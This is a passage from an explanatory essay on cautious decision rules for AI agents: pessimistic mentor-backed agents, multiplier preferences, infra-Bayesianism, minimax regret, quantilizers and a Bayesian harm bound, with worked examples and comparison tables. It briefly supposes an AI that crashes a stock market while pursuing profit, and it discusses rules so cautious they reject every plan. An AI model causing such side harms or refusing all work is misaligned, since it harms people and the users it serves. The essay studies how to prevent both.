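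The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent also considers a model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against this model, so the agent avoids causing the event as long as the model stays in its set. The probability that the agent ever causes the event without the mentor is at most

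(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, bringing this limit down to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%, so the models left out may have a total probability of at most one in ten million. With a β of 95%, the formula gives 5,000, which guarantees nothing.

This extreme pessimism also blocks good events that have never happened before, such as the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the first step. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models, and their performance results hold only in the limit. Like other maxmin agents, the agent can also reverse its plans, because it recalculates its set of models and its worst case at each step.

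The agent is no safer than a Bayesian in the example with success rates of 25% and 75%. After 55 successes in 100 trials, the 75% model has more than 99.99% of the posterior probability. With a β of 95%, the agent's set therefore contains only that model, so the agent accepts the losing plan.

### Smooth and multiplier preferences

The smooth model does little better here, because it gives the 25% model a weight of only about 1 in 59,000. With an exponential φ, the agent rejects the losing plan only if λ is above about 12.5.

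Multiplier preferences consider every possible success rate and charge for its distance from the reference. The worst case has a simple formula:

score = −θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)],

where u is the utility of the outcome and the average is over the reference distribution. With 75% as the reference, the agent rejects the plan if θ is below about 1.84. This rule can therefore protect an agent whose model is wrong, and it is easy to compute. Ranking plans by this score is also the same as maximising the average of −exp(−u/θ), so the agent replans consistently.

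But that equivalence means the agent penalises a well-understood gamble exactly as much as a poorly understood one with the same reference distribution. Neither theory determines the right λ or θ. If the agent has already shrunk its estimates, both models deduct from them a second time.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their whole environment. A hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "every other bit is 0", which corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The agent ranks policies by their worst case over that set. In the example with success rates, "the rate is somewhere between 25% and 75%" is a true hypothesis, and an agent that uses it rejects the losing plan.

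*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes even less complete hypotheses. In each state, they predict only what follows one recommended action, and give only a lower limit on how well that action turns out.

Infra-Bayesian agents also avoid the reversals of ordinary maxmin. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments:

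- In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The best plan without randomizing is always to say "tails", which earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Once the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen is indifferent, because either answer could earn nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts the part of its plan's average earnings that comes from the coin landing tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "tails" then scores at least 0.5, while saying "heads" could score as little as 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan.

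Formally, each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a return f at λE_μ[f] + b. After an observation, the agent removes the histories that the observation rules out and adds their value to the offset:

new b = b + λE_μ[value of the ruled-out histories].

It then rescales the whole set. This update also solves the earlier problem of the two programmes with rival theories. After the study ranks A first, choosing A scores 70 under both extreme priors, while saving 60 for certain scores only 55.8 under the worse one. The agent therefore follows the study and saves 70 lives on average instead of 60. However, its choices depend on events that did not occur, so it gives up consequentialism.

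*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. In the paper's main test of caution, an agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In risky worlds, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it chooses the 70% arm. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

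| Worlds | Bayesian's prior | Catastrophe rate, infra-Bayesian | Catastrophe rate, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Right | 4% | 4% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Wrong (1% risky) | 4% | 65% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Right | 0% | 1.5% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Caution does better by 600 when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, and worse by 39 when the prior is right and the world is probably safe. Going by these medians, caution is the better choice if the first situation has more than about a 6% chance of arising instead of the second. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which the state doesn't change, so it is far from a planner that searches millions of plans.

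The theory measures regret against the best worst case under the true hypothesis, which is a low standard if that hypothesis is vague. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this approach for repeated choices. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case with linear rewards and constraints. The algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they have no fast algorithm unless P equals NP.

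These learners are also not cautious in every sense. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler introductory algorithm deliberately tries options it knows little about, and otherwise chooses by optimistic estimates of the worst case. That is a good way to learn only if the agent can recover from any mistake it makes.

### Minimax regret

A minimax regret agent compares each plan with the best plan under every model P. A plan's regret under P is the best plan's expected value minus its own, and the agent picks the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest. An error that raises every plan's value by the same amount cancels out in the subtraction.

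This rule is less pessimistic than maxmin. In the example of the rival theories, after the study ranks A first, choosing A could fall short by at most 10 lives, while choosing the option that saves 60 for certain could fall short by about 24. The agent therefore follows the study, even without the infra-Bayesian update.

Its weakness is that plans it rejects affect its choice. In this constructed example, the agent considers two models:

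| Plan | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Y | 100 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Z | 0 | 120 | – | 100 |

The agent picks X if Z is available and Y if it isn't. If Z later expires, the agent switches from X to Y without having learned anything about either. Long searches make this worse, because the agent judges every plan against the best-looking one under each model. If the value of 120 is an estimation error, the optimizer's curse affects the choice even though the agent never picks Z.

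*Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) studies rules that return at most a fixed number of options. Such a rule could be useful when a person makes the final choice from a short list.

### Quantilizers

The rules so far change how an agent scores plans. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limit how hard the agent searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces them with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer, as defined in *when to use quantilization*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q by estimated utility.

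No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected size of any hidden harm grows by at most the same factor. If one in a million of the base plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan, while an agent that takes the plan with the highest estimate might pick one every time.

Best-of-n sampling has the same limit with q = 1/n, because drawing n candidates makes any one plan at most n times as likely. The limit holds for any pattern of errors, but it can be very loose. In the charity field with errors of 50, the average overestimate is 20 lives if underestimates count as zero. The limit for thirty draws is therefore 30 × 20 = 600 lives, but the top estimate was only 45 too high on average.

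Quantilizing each step of a plan separately weakens the guarantee. With q = 10% and ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to ten billion times more likely. Quantilizing the whole plan at once keeps that limit at ten, but the agent must then carry out the plan as chosen. A quantilizer can also pick a plan that another one dominates, because it chooses at random among those near the top. Its base distribution limits how safe it can be. The original guarantee assumes that the unmeasured part of a plan's value is never positive. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as harms, a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

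Demski especially likes that quantilizers can safely optimise harder when their designers are more certain about the goal. Representing uncertainty about the goal may justify only a limited amount of search, however carefully the agent does it.

### A cautious bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) let another system choose the plan and propose a test for vetoing its choice. They compare the test to consulting a committee in which one member has the correct theory. The others could outvote that member, but the highest probability of harm that anyone on the committee predicts can't be lower than the correct probability.

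A theory is on the committee if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory is always on the committee with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm that any committee theory predicts for an action is then a valid upper limit on that action's harm. This holds for every action at once, so a longer search does not weaken the limit.

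The experiment used ten slot machine arms and 1,024 possible reward patterns. An arm that paid too much exploded and ended the episode. The episode also ended if the test rejected every action. A guarantee with δ = 5% needs an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the test rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With intermediate values, it performed much like a veto based on the ordinary average probability of harm. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.

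Small risks also add up over a long plan. A veto that allows a 10% chance of harm at each step would allow a 93% chance of at least one harm over 25 steps.

For realistic problems, the agent would need a learned approximation of the bound, which would reintroduce the optimizer's curse. A search through millions of plans would tend to find those whose harm the approximation underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this problem as open, along with how to limit excessive caution.

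### The candidates compared

In the table, "avoids" allows for ties, which maxmin, infra-Bayesian and minimax regret agents must break in favour of the better plan.

| Rule | Weak evidence | Long searches and shared errors | Replanning | Dominated plans | If no plan is safe | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low confidence bound | Marks plans down | Stricter for longer searches | Can reverse | Avoids | May reject everything | Needs tiny probabilities |
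| Hierarchical Bayes | Shrinks estimates | Sound if the model is right | Consistent | Avoids | Takes the best average | Approximate |
| Maxmin over probable models | Marks plans down if models disagree | Sound if the true model is in the set | Can reverse | Avoids | Asks a mentor | Simple cases |
| Smooth model | Shrinks, then deducts again | Depends on its beliefs about models | Consistent in recursive form | Avoids | Takes the best score | Approximate |
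| Multiplier preferences | Penalises known risk too | Covers models near the reference | Consistent | Avoids | Takes the best score | Easy |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Marks plans down if the description is vague | Sound if a partial description is true | Consistent | Avoids | Takes the best worst case | Special cases |
| Minimax regret | Only if models disagree | Overestimated rivals distort it | Can reverse | Avoids | Takes the smallest regret | Needs the best plan under each model |
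| Quantilizer | Ignores it | Limits the harm from any error | Must fix the whole plan | Can pick them | Picks one anyway | Easy |
| Bound on harm | Uses the highest plausible harm | Sound if the true theory is included | Can reverse | Depends on the planner | Stops | Hard |

### Shrinkage first, then a worst case

No single rule meets every requirement, but some rules work well together. An agent could shrink its estimates under each of several plausible priors and models, then apply maxmin to the results, as in the earlier example with an unknown τ. This avoids penalising noise twice.

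A constructed test shows what this gains and loses. An agent compares 250,000 grounded and 250,000 speculative programmes. The best-looking grounded one saves 410 lives on average. The speculative estimates have a standard deviation of either 224 or 447, which the agent can measure almost exactly from so many programmes. But it doesn't know whether the errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 150 or 200. The table gives the average number of lives the chosen programme saves.

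| Rule | Spread 224, errors 200 | Spread 224, errors 150 | Spread 447, errors 200 | Spread 447, errors 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 205 | 563 | 1,639 | 1,818 |
| Posterior mean, assuming errors of 150 | 205 | 563 | 1,639 | 1,818 |
| Shrinkage, then the worst case over both error sizes | 410 | 410 | 1,639 | 1,818 |
| Worst case without learning from the spread | 410 | 410 | 410 | 410 |

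The last rule allows for true differences with a standard deviation as low as 50, whatever the estimates look like. When speculative programmes really do vary widely, it misses the chance to save more than 1,200 lives. First using the spread of the estimates to learn how much the programmes vary removes that loss, and the worst case then covers only the uncertainty that remains.

The remaining caution saves about 200 lives if the errors are large and loses about 150 if they are small. A Bayesian who gives the smaller errors a probability above 57% would choose the speculative programme when the spread is 224, and would do better on average if that probability is right. In this test, using the worst case is the same as assuming the larger errors, and deducting 4.75 standard errors, based on the larger errors, would lead to the same choices. So the combination doesn't beat every simpler rule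 here, but it does show the agent which assumption its choice depends on.

The agent should choose its set of models and its rule before it sees the estimates, and keep to them. Otherwise it can lose the benefit of evidence, like the evaluator who always takes the certain 60. An infra-Bayesian update is one way to keep to the original plan, although only simple versions are practical so far.

The best choice of rule depends on what the agent has to work with:

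- If it has measured the outcomes of many similar plans and can afford mistakes, hierarchical Bayes alone is the best choice, and a further penalty would mostly waste value.
- If a few plausible models disagree and mistakes are costly, it should shrink first and then take the worst case over those models.
- If some mistakes would be irreversible, it also needs a separate veto on harm and a mentor or safe default for when every plan fails the test.
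- If it has no model it can trust, even as a partial description, a worst case over its models offers little protection. It should then search less, and stay close to plans that people already know to be safe.
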